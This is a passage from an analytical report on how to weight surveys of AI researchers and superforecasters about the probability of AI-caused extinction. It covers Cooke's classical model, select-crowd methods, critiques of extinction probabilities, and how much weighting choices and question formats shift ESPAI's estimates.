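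The most important result for weighting is that people who were more accurate on the 38 questions did not have noticeably different views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. Performance in this tournament therefore supports neither the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% nor the experts' estimate of 3%.

Skilled forecasters do not always give low estimates of AI risk. A reader commenting on the tournament's announcement listed some of the strongest performers in a separate forecasting contest, including the group Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus, and noted that their estimates were higher than the average superforecaster's. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that belonging to the same community might explain the pattern.

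### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that for LEAP, its three-year series of surveys about AI, the institute has recruited more than 330 experts, whom it describes as leading figures in their fields, and 60 superforecasters. The experts therefore qualify by their credentials, while the superforecasters qualify by their results in tournaments about geopolitics rather than AI.

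LEAP sorts its experts by the work they do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 respondents to the second survey, held in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. More than half came from economics or policy, so "the median expert" in LEAP means something quite different from the median respondent in ESPAI.

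*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and the rest from each person's own uncertainty. Since the institute saw no systematic differences between the four professions, most of that disagreement must be among people in the same profession, and weighting by profession would not change it.

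The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth survey, conducted in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. In 2022 superforecasters had been far less worried than experts about extinction, but they were slightly more worried about this smaller disaster, so they evidently aren't sceptical of every kind of harm from AI. Their doubts may concern the steps between a serious accident and extinction.

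The same survey asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's summary gives medians for experts only, under different assumptions about how fast AI advances before 2030. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work, the median is 10%. These figures cannot be compared directly with ESPAI's, which are for an extinction-level outcome. Killing a tenth of humanity would not count as that outcome, but people permanently losing control of their future would, even if nobody died.

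To combine 2% and 10% into a single estimate, an analyst needs to know how likely each speed of progress is. For LEAP's first report, respondents estimated what percentage of panel members would choose each description of progress at the end of 2030. The report presented the 23% for "rapid" as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. But someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that all of them will. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected the report.

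LEAP's forecasters also seem to have underestimated the pace of AI progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute has acknowledged about its median expert. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact when the institute repeated a question from the first survey nine months later. An upward revision doesn't mean the earlier estimate was unreasonable, but this one is in the direction the tournament scores would lead one to expect, and both groups made the mistake despite their different credentials.

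Forecasters who underestimate AI progress don't necessarily underestimate its danger. LEAP's experts think rapid progress makes catastrophe about five times as likely, so if they have underestimated the chance of rapid progress, they should raise their overall risk estimate to be consistent. But a forecaster could also take the past few years as evidence that AI can become much more capable without a catastrophe following.

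### From short questions to a single event

There is little reason to weight forecasts of extinction, which nobody can check, by a credential that does not predict accuracy on checkable questions. Academic rank and citations have not predicted accuracy, at least in forecasts of experimental results. Standing among colleagues has at best a weak link with accuracy, and fame appears to have a negative one. Eminent researchers may judge extinction risk better than they judge other things, but weighting by citations for that reason gives up the usual argument for credentials, which is that they show good judgement in general.

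Doing well on short-term questions counts less in favor of a forecaster's long-term predictions than doing badly counts against them, because the skill may not carry over. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within about two years. Many of these concerned elections, wars and treaties, for which history offers plenty of comparable cases. Someone predicting whether a ceasefire will hold can start from how often past ceasefires collapsed, but there is no comparable record for the arrival of machines more capable than people. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters may be limited in anticipating rare or unprecedented events.

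Small probabilities are hard to score even when there are many comparable events. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chances of many independent events, each with a true probability of 3%. One always says 3%, like the AI experts, and the other always says 0.38%, like the superforecasters. Whenever an event doesn't happen, the forecaster who says 0.38% scores slightly better. It would take about 680 events for the 3% forecaster's expected lead in Brier score to reach twice its standard error. Extinction by 2100 is a single event, and the forecasts can be scored only if it doesn't happen. The lower estimate will then score better, whichever was more reasonable.

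Researchers can instead ask about earlier developments that would make catastrophe more or less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a follow-up with 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The organisers asked them to look for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Those answers can show which group's account of how AI develops is more accurate, though they can't prove either figure right.

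Forecasting questions need careful wording. Open Philanthropy reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to mark as right or wrong. Precise questions can still exclude relevant events. LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, but this did not count because the models had already been released.

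The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, their Brier scores on that question will be 0.83 and 0.98. After the batch resolves, the institute plans to check again whether the most accurate forecasters hold different views on long-term existential risk.

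## Weighting by tested accuracy

Credentials are at best an indirect sign of accuracy. An analyst can instead test respondents on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. The best-developed method for calculating these performance weights is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke devised at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s.

### Cooke's classical model

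To estimate how fast an ice sheet will melt, an analyst asks each expert that question and about ten test questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers: a low one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These percentiles divide the range into four intervals, which should contain the true value with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

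The first score measures calibration. Let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of the N true values that fell in each interval. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the mismatch between these shares and the stated probabilities as

D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch of at least D by chance. Analysts calculate it by treating D as approximately chi-squared with three degrees of freedom. Scores range from 0 (poor) to 1 (good).

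Experts could achieve good calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the second score rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst chooses a baseline range and usually spreads probability evenly across it. If gᵢ is the share of that range in interval i, then

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / gᵢ)

and the information score is the average over all the test questions. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that calibration reaches a cutoff α:

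weight = calibration × information if calibration ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

Suppose ten test questions all ask for a percentage, with 0 to 100 as the baseline range. The true values are 12, 33, 42, 45, 48, 52, 55, 58, 67 and 91. To keep the arithmetic short, each of two experts repeats the same three percentile values for every question.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentiles given | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
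| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Share of weight without a cutoff | 62% | 38% |

Expert B's 90% ranges contained only six of the ten true values, but their narrowness offsets much of the poor calibration. It would not offset much worse calibration. If the answers 42 and 58 had been 38 and 62, B's calibration score would have been 0.002 and B's share of the weight about 1%. Calibration scores often differ between experts by factors of thousands, while information scores differ much less, so calibration largely determines the weights.

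The cutoff exists so that, in the long run, experts get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The analyst tries each possible cutoff, combines the probability distributions of the experts who pass it, and keeps the cutoff whose combination scores best on the test questions. Here the chosen cutoff would keep both experts. Their combined 90% range runs from about 21 to 79, which is slightly narrower than A's range and contains the same eight true values.

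Cooke describes in Resources magazine how 48 experts at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, and the average of the experts' middle values was over 500. Combining their distributions with equal weights gave a middle value of 286 and a 90% range of 1 to 4,769. Weighting them by performance gave a middle value of 230 and a 90% range of 60 to 350.

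### How performance weights have done

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 on subjects ranging from invasive carp to earthquakes. In all but one, weighting experts by performance gave a higher product of calibration and information than weighting them equally. That is an easy test to pass, because the analysts scored the weights on the same questions they had used to set them.

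For a harder test, Colson and Cooke calculated the weights from 80% of the questions and scored them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. But their typical advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

All of the remaining advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, performance weights produced about twice as much information as equal weights but only three-quarters of the calibration score. An update by Cooke and colleagues in 2020 found the same pattern: performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies, but their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. That trade-off may suit someone who needs a usable range for next year's gas leaks, but ESPAI respondents give a single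 probability of extinction, so there is no range to narrow.

Performance weights also improve central estimates, though by less than Cooke and colleagues' summary suggests. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, so the reduction is 39%, not the 65% they report. Most of that reduction came from combining the experts' whole distributions, which made errors 32% smaller even with equal weights. Performance weights removed about 12% of the remaining error, measured on the same questions used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke describe an earlier analysis in which Eggstaff and colleagues used held-out questions. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one 74% of the time.

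Robert Clemen questioned in 2008 whether the advantage would hold on new questions. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which is well within chance. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, took 13 studies with enough questions to split in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke gave the probability of this happening by chance as 0.0012, but the correct figure is 0.0047, because 0.0012 is the probability for 21 comparisons. The two comparisons from each study also involve the same people, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than he claimed.

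Cooke also objected that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, and their combined forecast for tails is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the weight. The combined forecast for the missing tail is then only 32%. This happens whichever question is removed, because removing a question favours whoever answered it badly. The objection to Clemen's method is sound, though it doesn't show that the true advantage of performance weights is large.

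Other critics doubt that experts differ enough in skill to justify weights. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, describe a heated debate over whether anyone can measure stable differences between individuals. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel. If the members differed only in luck, the shuffled panels should score about the same as the real one. But in 20 of 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than those of 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce that result in only two or three studies. Cooke and colleagues also estimated that about a fifth of panels might contain no real differences in skill.

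Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, who were outside Cooke's group, reported mixed results in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. They had 58 people in eight groups make forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral a future survey would find bleached. The best versions of the weights raised the median information score from 1.14 to about 1.6 but left the median calibration score at 0.36. They concluded that nobody can guarantee in advance that weighting will bring an improvement.

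### Ice sheets and nuclear reactors

Climate scientists have used the classical model to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Coastal planners need these estimates decades before anyone can check them. In a 2019 study by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, 20 experts answered 16 test questions before giving their estimates. Their combined 90% range under high warming included a rise of more than two metres by 2100.

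The weights behind such a result can be unstable. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated them from different sets of 13 of the 16 questions, 12 of the 20 experts never received any weight. Of the other eight, seven had all the weight on some sets and none on others. In an earlier ice-sheet study with ten experts, performance weights scored about two and a half times as high as equal weights on the original test questions but 12% lower than equal weights on held-out ones. A particular set of weights may therefore perform poorly even though the method has a good average record.

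Nuclear safety analysts have often preferred equal weights. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's major 1990 study of accident risks at five power plants gave every expert's distribution equal weight. Its 1997 guidance on earthquake hazards at nuclear sites also favours equal weights, after experts have studied the same data and challenged one another's interpretations. The guidance is meant to represent the range of views in the informed scientific community, and a method that gives most of the weight to two or three people can't easily do that. With equal weights, a regulator also doesn't have to defend a ranking of experts to a plant's opponents. But practice varies, and Cooke and colleagues list a 1990s project by the European Union and the commission among the classical model's main applications.

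### Two simpler methods

Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed a simpler approach in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014). An analyst ranks people by their accuracy on a few recent questions, then takes a simple average of the answers from the top five or so. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, such groups were accurate in a wide range of conditions. They did well where the full crowd was inaccurate because few members knew much, and where relying on the single best person was risky.

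Five people are enough because averaging their estimates removes 80% of the variance due to errors they don't share. Adding a sixth person helps little and may make the average less accurate if that person is much less accurate than the others.

In a survey as large as ESPAI, this method can select respondents who were lucky rather than skilled. If 1,500 respondents answer ten yes-or-no questions, each with a 60% chance of getting any one right, and their results are independent, about nine of them will get all ten right. The "top five" would then be a random draw from those nine. Choosing the best tenth of respondents would be safer than choosing the best five, and asking more questions would help further.

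In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015), David Budescu and Eva Chen measure how much each person contributes to the crowd's accuracy by comparing its average score with and without that person. They drop everyone who makes the crowd less accurate and weight the rest by how much they improve it. Among 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, this method did better than weighting people equally or by their own accuracy.

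Contribution and accuracy can differ. Suppose three people forecast a benchmark score of 58%, 58% and 40%, and the true score is 50%. The third person is the least accurate but contributes the most, because the average is 52% with their forecast and 58% without it. Removing either of the others would change the average to 49%, slightly closer to the truth. The method therefore rewards people whose errors offset those of the majority.

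In AI, weighting by tested accuracy could strongly favour people who expected rapid progress on benchmarks, since most forecasters underestimated it. Expecting that progress doesn't make them better judges of catastrophic risk.

### Test questions for AI researchers

A survey of AI researchers could include test questions that resolve within a year or two. These questions should cover more than benchmarks, because catastrophe also depends on how people and governments respond.

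| Area | Possible question | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | What will be the highest verified score on a named new benchmark at the end of 2027? | Judgement of capability |
| Incidents | How many incidents from 2027 will the AI Incident Database list by March 2028? | Judgement of how often systems fail or people misuse them |
| Adoption | What share of US firms will tell the Census Bureau in December 2027 that they use AI? | Judgement of how far people rely on AI |
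| Regulation | Will the European Commission have fined the developer of a general-purpose AI model under the AI Act by the end of 2027? | Judgement of whether governments act |

Hemming and colleagues list features of good test questions that apply here. The questions should draw on the knowledge needed to answer the main question and use a similar format. They should be neither easy to guess nor so hard that an expert has no basis for an answer, and at least two specialists should review them. Questions about the future are better than questions about the past, partly because respondents can't look up the answers.

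The first three questions are about quantities, so respondents could give percentiles and the analyst could apply the classical model directly. The fourth is about a single event. Hanea and colleagues explain that, to apply the model to such questions, experts sort events into probability bins, such as 10% to 20%, and the analyst checks how many events in each bin happened. This requires many more questions.

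The choice of questions can determine which group scores better. Suppose a doubter gives every dramatic development a 10% chance and a believer gives each a 40% chance. On 20 yes-or-no questions, the doubter gets the better Brier score if fewer than five of the developments happen, and the believer does if more than five happen. An analyst will therefore favor doubters by including many unlikely events, or believers by picking fast-moving benchmarks. To limit this bias, each group should write half the questions, and the analyst should fix the list and the scoring rule before seeing any answers about extinction. Asking about quantities also reduces the problem, because neither group can do well by giving the same answer every time.

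Respondents would also need more time and help than ESPAI gives them. Twenty questions with three percentiles each would add 60 numbers to a questionnaire that takes about fifteen minutes. Cooke and colleagues advise against measuring uncertainty by sending questionnaires to a long list of experts, and recommend interviews or supervised group sessions. AI Impacts could invite a random sample of, say, 150 respondents to a paid online session. It could then check whether more accurate researchers give different estimates of an extinction-level outcome, since performance weights would change little if they don't.

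### Would the skill carry over?

A respondent who does well on these questions probably follows AI closely and knows the limits of their own knowledge, and both should help them estimate the risk of catastrophe. Someone who is always overconfident may give extinction a probability of 0.001% or 95% without good reason, and weighting by calibration test results would reduce that person's influence in either case.

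Accuracy on test questions is more relevant to some parts of catastrophic risk than to others. Benchmark forecasts test judgement of whether AI will become capable enough to be dangerous. Incident forecasts are somewhat relevant to loss of control, though many reported incidents are misuse or ordinary malfunctions. Adoption and regulation forecasts test whether a respondent understands how society responds to AI in normal times, but society may respond differently to a system that resists shutdown. No test question covers the last step, from a disaster to human extinction.

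An analyst could therefore ask respondents for a separate probability at each step and weight each answer by the respondent's score on the relevant test. A researcher who predicts benchmarks well but regulation badly would count for more on capability and less on how governments respond. This is better than giving each respondent one overall weight, but answers on the last step would still need equal weights.

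Researchers could also measure how quickly skill declines as forecasts extend further into the future. They could rank people by their accuracy on one-year questions and check whether the top-ranked people also do better on three-year and five-year questions answered on the same day. If those people did no better than others on the five-year questions, there would be little reason to expect them to do better on a question about the rest of human history. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on the first questions to resolve was almost unrelated to views on long-run risk, so weighting by it would hardly have changed the estimate.

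### Can anyone validate a probability of extinction?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject probability estimates of catastrophic risk from AI altogether. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* examines possible justifications for such estimates and finds none adequate.

One possible basis for estimating catastrophic risk from AI is a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of many similar drivers. As far as anyone knows, no species has built machines more capable than itself, so the estimate depends on which cases are used instead. Comparing AI with earlier technologies suggests a risk near zero, while comparing it with the arrival of a more intelligent species suggests a high one.

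A tested theory can also support a forecast. Astronomers can calculate the chance of a large asteroid hitting Earth from well-tested laws of motion, even though nobody has seen one destroy a civilisation. There is no comparable theory of how AI systems acquire goals or how societies lose control of them.

That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. But such records come from events with precedents, and accuracy scores barely change when a forecaster misjudges a small risk. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such estimates are guesses which look more precise than they are, and that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of them.

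This objection applies more strongly to AI than to Cooke's usual subjects. Nobody can yet check a forecast of sea level in 2100 either, but ice-sheet experts can base theirs on physics, satellite measurements and records of past melting, and their test questions concern the same kind of quantity as the main question. AI researchers would be tested on events in ordinary years and then asked about a catastrophe unlike anything in those years.

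AI Impacts replies that governments can't avoid guessing. A minister who allows the release of a powerful model because nobody can estimate the risk has acted as if the risk were acceptably small. AI Impacts concedes that there is little reason to think researchers' forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It says the better response is often to analyze the problem urgently rather than to act on the exact figures.

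The reply shows that officials need some judgement of the risk, but not that a survey can provide an accurate one. How accurate it must be depends on the decision. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and a government would pay for it if it lowered the probability of extinction by at least 0.1 percentage points. The measure is then worthwhile if the risk is at least 1%. ESPAI's 2024 median of 10% and mean of 18.3% are both above that threshold, so choosing between them wouldn't change the decision. The superforecasters' 0.38% would reverse it, and no test has shown which group is right.

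If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no weight can make the estimate demonstrably more accurate, whether it comes from citations or from a test. The survey would then be useful only as a record of what researchers think, which calls for equal counting or, at most, correction weights. Someone who accepts AI Impacts' reply may use performance weights, but only as far as they believe that skill carries over. One way to express this is

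weight = (1 − λ) + λv

where v is the weight that a respondent earned on the test, scaled to average 1, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 for how far the analyst trusts the test. Narayanan and Kapoor's position amounts to setting λ at 0. With λ at 0.2, a respondent whose test result would earn triple weight counts 1.4 times as much as average. The comparison of one-year and five-year forecasts could help to set an upper limit on λ, since skill that fades within five years deserves little trust on a question with no deadline.

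## How far each choice moves the estimate

Nobody appears to have published ESPAI's extinction estimate under different weights, although AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers. Adamczewski's reanalysis covers the timing questions. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares researchers' answers to the general extinction question with those of AI models, but does not divide the researchers into groups. For now, an analyst has to estimate the effect of weighting from the group results in the paper by Grace and colleagues. All the weighted figures below are estimated this way, and some also depend on an assumed group size.

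### Years in the field and citations

Suppose every respondent gets a weight of 1, plus 1 more for each threshold they have reached of five, ten and twenty years in their field. A newcomer counts once and someone with 25 years counts four times. An analyst would get the same result by pooling four overlapping groups (all respondents, those with at least five years, those with at least ten and those with at least twenty), because the person with 25 years is in all four.

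Any weight that never falls as years increase, and that changes only at these thresholds, can be built in this way. Let cₖ be the weight added at threshold k, Nₖ the number of people who have reached it, and sₖ the share of them who gave an "extremely bad" long-run outcome at least a 5% chance. Then

weighted share = Σ cₖNₖsₖ / Σ cₖNₖ

Because the weights never fall as seniority rises, the weighted estimate is an average of four shares for 2023: 57.8% for all respondents, and 54.4%, 51.4% and 48.0% for those with at least five, ten and twenty years' seniority. It must therefore lie between 48.0% and 57.8%, however steeply the weights rise. If half of respondents have at least five years, 30% at least ten and 15% at least twenty, weights of one to four give 55.2%.

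The lower limit matters because the median is below 5% if fewer than half of respondents answer 5% or more. At 48.0%, the share is only just under half, and the median would return to 5% if three more respondents in a hundred had answered 5%. But because respondents favor round numbers, the median could be 4%, 3% or even 2%.

Only extreme weights would bring the weighted share down to 50%. If 15% of respondents have at least 20 years in their field, each of them would have to count about 27 times as much as a less experienced respondent. The 48.0% is also uncertain, because it probably comes from only about fifty people.

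For citations, the four shares range from 56.3% to 62.3%, so any weight that rises only at the published thresholds gives a result in that range. More than half the weight is therefore on answers of 5% or more, so the median cannot fall below 5%. It is also unlikely to reach 10%, because even at 62.3%, about 80% of that weight would have to be on answers of 10% or more, compared with 66% in the whole sample.

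These limits do not apply to weights that keep rising between or beyond the thresholds, such as weights proportional to citations. With those weights, the result would depend largely on a few extremely highly cited people, for whom Grace and colleagues give no separate figure.

### Employer, amount of thought and region

When an analyst combines several groups, the combined median also lies between the lowest and highest group medians, whatever the weights. If a number is below every group median, fewer than half the people in each group gave that answer or a lower one. Those answers therefore carry less than half of the total weight, so the combined median must be higher than that number. The same reasoning shows that the combined median can't be above the highest group median.

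Weighting respondents by whether they work in academia or industry leaves the 2023 survey's median estimate of extinction risk at 5%, but dividing the sample in other ways can change it more. Counting only respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines would raise the median to 9%, and counting only those who had studied in Asia would raise it to 10%.

Weighting by employer can change the mean even when academics and industry researchers have the same median. Suppose both groups have a median of 5% and the lower half of each averages 3%, but the upper half averages 27% among academics and 37% among industry researchers. The group means are then 15% and 20%. If a sixth of respondents work in industry, counting them twice raises the overall mean from 15.8% to 16.4%.

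The effect is small because doubling the weight of a sixth of the sample only raises its share of the total weight from 17% to 29%. Kauk reports a standard deviation of 23.0 percentage points for answers to the general question, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. For any set of weights, the covariance identity gives the change in the mean as 23.0 points times the standard deviation of the rescaled weights times the correlation between weight and answer.

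For example, weights that halve the effective sample size have a standard deviation equal to their mean. Years in the field correlated at about 0.07 with whether people gave the long-run outcome at least 5%. If a credential is related about as weakly to answers on the general question, weighting by it this unequally would move the mean by 1.6 percentage points. Moving the mean by five points would require a correlation of 0.22. For comparison, the unweighted mean of 16.2% has a margin of sampling error of about 1.2 points either way.

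Kauk's figures also show how much the geometric mean of odds depends on the number that replaces answers of 0%. If the middle 90% of answers start at 0%, at least about 5% of respondents answered 0%. If 5% did, changing the replacement from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the pooled odds by 11%.

### Correcting for who answered

Correction weights depend on response rates, which Grace and colleagues estimated, and on each group's share of the sampling frame, which they mostly did not publish. The table assumes that a quarter of the frame works in industry, a fifth has at least 1,000 citations and a tenth are women. Among respondents with a usable forecast of high-level machine intelligence, 39% had studied in Asia. Asia's share of the frame is derived from that figure, assuming that people who had studied there responded at the same rate as people based there.

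| Group | Share of respondents | Share of frame | Change in mean if the group averages 10 points more than others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry staff | 16% | 25% | +0.9 points |
| People in Asia | 39% | 46% | +0.7 points |
| At least 1,000 citations | 14% | 20% | +0.6 points |
| Women | 7% | 10% | +0.3 points |

If all four groups averaged ten points more than everyone else and the effects added up, the 2023 mean would rise by about 2.5 points, from 16.2% to 18.7%. If they all averaged ten points less, it would fall to 13.7%. The true effect is probably much smaller. On the long-run question, highly cited authors were only about one percentage point more likely than others to give an estimate of at least 5%, so correcting for citations changes the share of respondents who did so by about 0.1 points.

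AI Impacts points out that correcting for Asia would raise the estimate, since researchers there were less likely to respond and those who did were more worried. But the correction is unlikely to change the median. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and the median reaches 10% when that share reaches 50%. Raising Asia's share of the sample from 39% to 46% would bring it to 50% only if about 72% of respondents from Asia gave at least 10%, compared with 31% of the others.

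### Adding the missing company staff

How many of the frontier staff missing from the 2024 round would it take to change the result? Across the three versions of the extinction question, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%, as Portfolio reported. To raise the median to 25%, answers that high would need half the total weight. If a share s of the added staff answered at least 25%, the weight they would need is

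w = (50% − 26%) / (s − 26%)

| Staff answering 25% or more | Share of total weight needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 71% |
| 70% | 55% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 100% | 32% |

To raise the median to 25%, frontier staff would need about a third of the total weight, even if every one of them answered at least 25%. Their true share of the field is surely much smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* recruited people who work on AI risk, and nine of its experts worked at frontier AI companies, or 4% of those whose type of employer is known. If frontier staff made up 4% of an enlarged ESPAI sample and 80% of them answered at least 25%, the share of all respondents answering that high would rise from 26% to 28%. The median would reach 25% only if each frontier employee counted about 19 times as much as any other researcher.

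The mean is easier to move. If frontier staff averaged 40%, giving them a tenth of the weight would raise the pooled 2024 mean from 18.2% to 20.4%.

Lowering the 2024 median would be much easier than raising it to 25%. Only 51% of the pooled answers were 10% or higher. If the survey missed a sceptical group in which 30% would have answered 10% or higher, adding that group with just 5% of the total weight would bring the median below 10%. An analyst who tests only whether more worried insiders would raise the estimate could easily overlook this.

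### Averages, wording, years and panels

Reporting the mean instead of the median changes the headline estimate more than giving industry researchers ten times the weight of academics. In 2023 the mean for the general question was more than three times the median, and in 2024 it was nearly twice the median. Question wording also matters, with a median of 10% for the question about inability to control AI and 5% for the general one.

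The effect of the survey year depends on the question and on whether the mean or the median is used. The general question's median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but its mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. If about half of the 2024 respondents received the general question and their answers were as widely spread as in 2023, the rise in the mean is about twice its standard error, so it may be real but is close to what chance could produce. On the long-run question, the mean for an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. Grace and colleagues invited authors from four more venues for the 2023 survey, so opinion may have changed less than those means suggest.

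A wholly different panel can change the median by a factor of about ten, as the Harvard audience showed. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was nearly eight times the superforecasters', and the median for experts on nuclear and biological risks fell in between, at 2%. The AI experts' figure is imprecise, though. Grace and colleagues quote 95% confidence intervals of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters, which overlap slightly.

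Kauk put ESPAI's general question to 241 language models instead of people, and their median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among researchers. That narrow spread is no reason to give the models extra weight, because Kauk thinks their answers probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appeared in 18% of the models' explanations. Adding the models' answers to a survey of researchers would partly count the earlier surveys again.

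### Changing the answer format

The largest effect comes from question format. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Participants gave lower estimates when they saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

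The experiment changed two things together, so the result could come from the examples, the "1 in X" format or both. The examples may have acted as an anchor. Someone who has just read that lightning kills one person in 300,000 may hesitate to give extinction a 5% probability, which is 15,000 times as high. The format could also matter, because someone asked for a percentage may think only of whole numbers from 0 to 100, almost all of which are too high for a very unlikely event.

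Grace doubts that this explains ESPAI's results. A researcher who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, which makes a median of 5% hard to explain. Many respondents also gave much higher answers, and it would be strange for someone who meant a tiny chance to answer 50%. She also knows of only one experiment that found the effect, and says the lower answers may not be more reliable.

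Grace's argument shows that rounding up can't explain the median, but it doesn't show that researchers would give similar answers in another format. Someone without a settled opinion might say 5% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10,000 when asked for odds, and sincerely mean both. Grace also points out that people who had thought more about AI's impacts, and so had probably seen examples of rare events, did not give lower estimates, but self-selection could hide the effect of seeing those examples.

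Question format also affects AI researchers' answers. ESPAI randomly asks some respondents for the year in which high-level machine intelligence will have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. In 2023, the date by which it had a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. That difference is a factor of two rather than a million, and it concerns dates. But even a tenfold fall in researchers' extinction estimates in the "1 in X" format would be larger than the effect of any credential in the 2023 group results.

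The next table brings these choices together. Effects on different questions are not directly comparable, so each row names its question.

| Question | Choice | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| General extinction question, 2023 | Mean instead of median | 5% becomes 16.2% | Published |
| General extinction question, 2023 | Correction weights, if four groups all average 10 points more | Mean rises by about 2.5 points | Calculated with assumed group sizes |
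| General extinction question | 2024 round instead of 2023 | Median 5% becomes 10%, mean 16.2% becomes 18.3% | Published |
| Extinction questions, 2023 | Control version instead of general | Median 5% becomes 10% | Published |
| Extinction questions, 2023 | Any weights for academia and industry | Median stays at 5% | Calculated |
| Extinction questions, 2023 | Only people who had thought a lot | Median 5% becomes 9% | Published |
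| Extinction questions, 2023 | Only people who studied in Asia | Median 5% becomes 10% | Published |
| Extinction questions pooled, 2024 | Adding frontier staff, 80% of whom answer at least 25% | Median reaches 25% only if they get 44% of the weight | Calculated with assumed answers |
| Long-run question, 2023 | More weight for years in the field | Share giving at least 5% stays between 48.0% and 57.8% | Calculated |
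| Long-run question, 2023 | More weight for citations | Share giving at least 5% stays between 56.3% and 62.3% | Calculated |
| Long-run question | 2022 round instead of 2023 | Mean 9% becomes 14% | Published |
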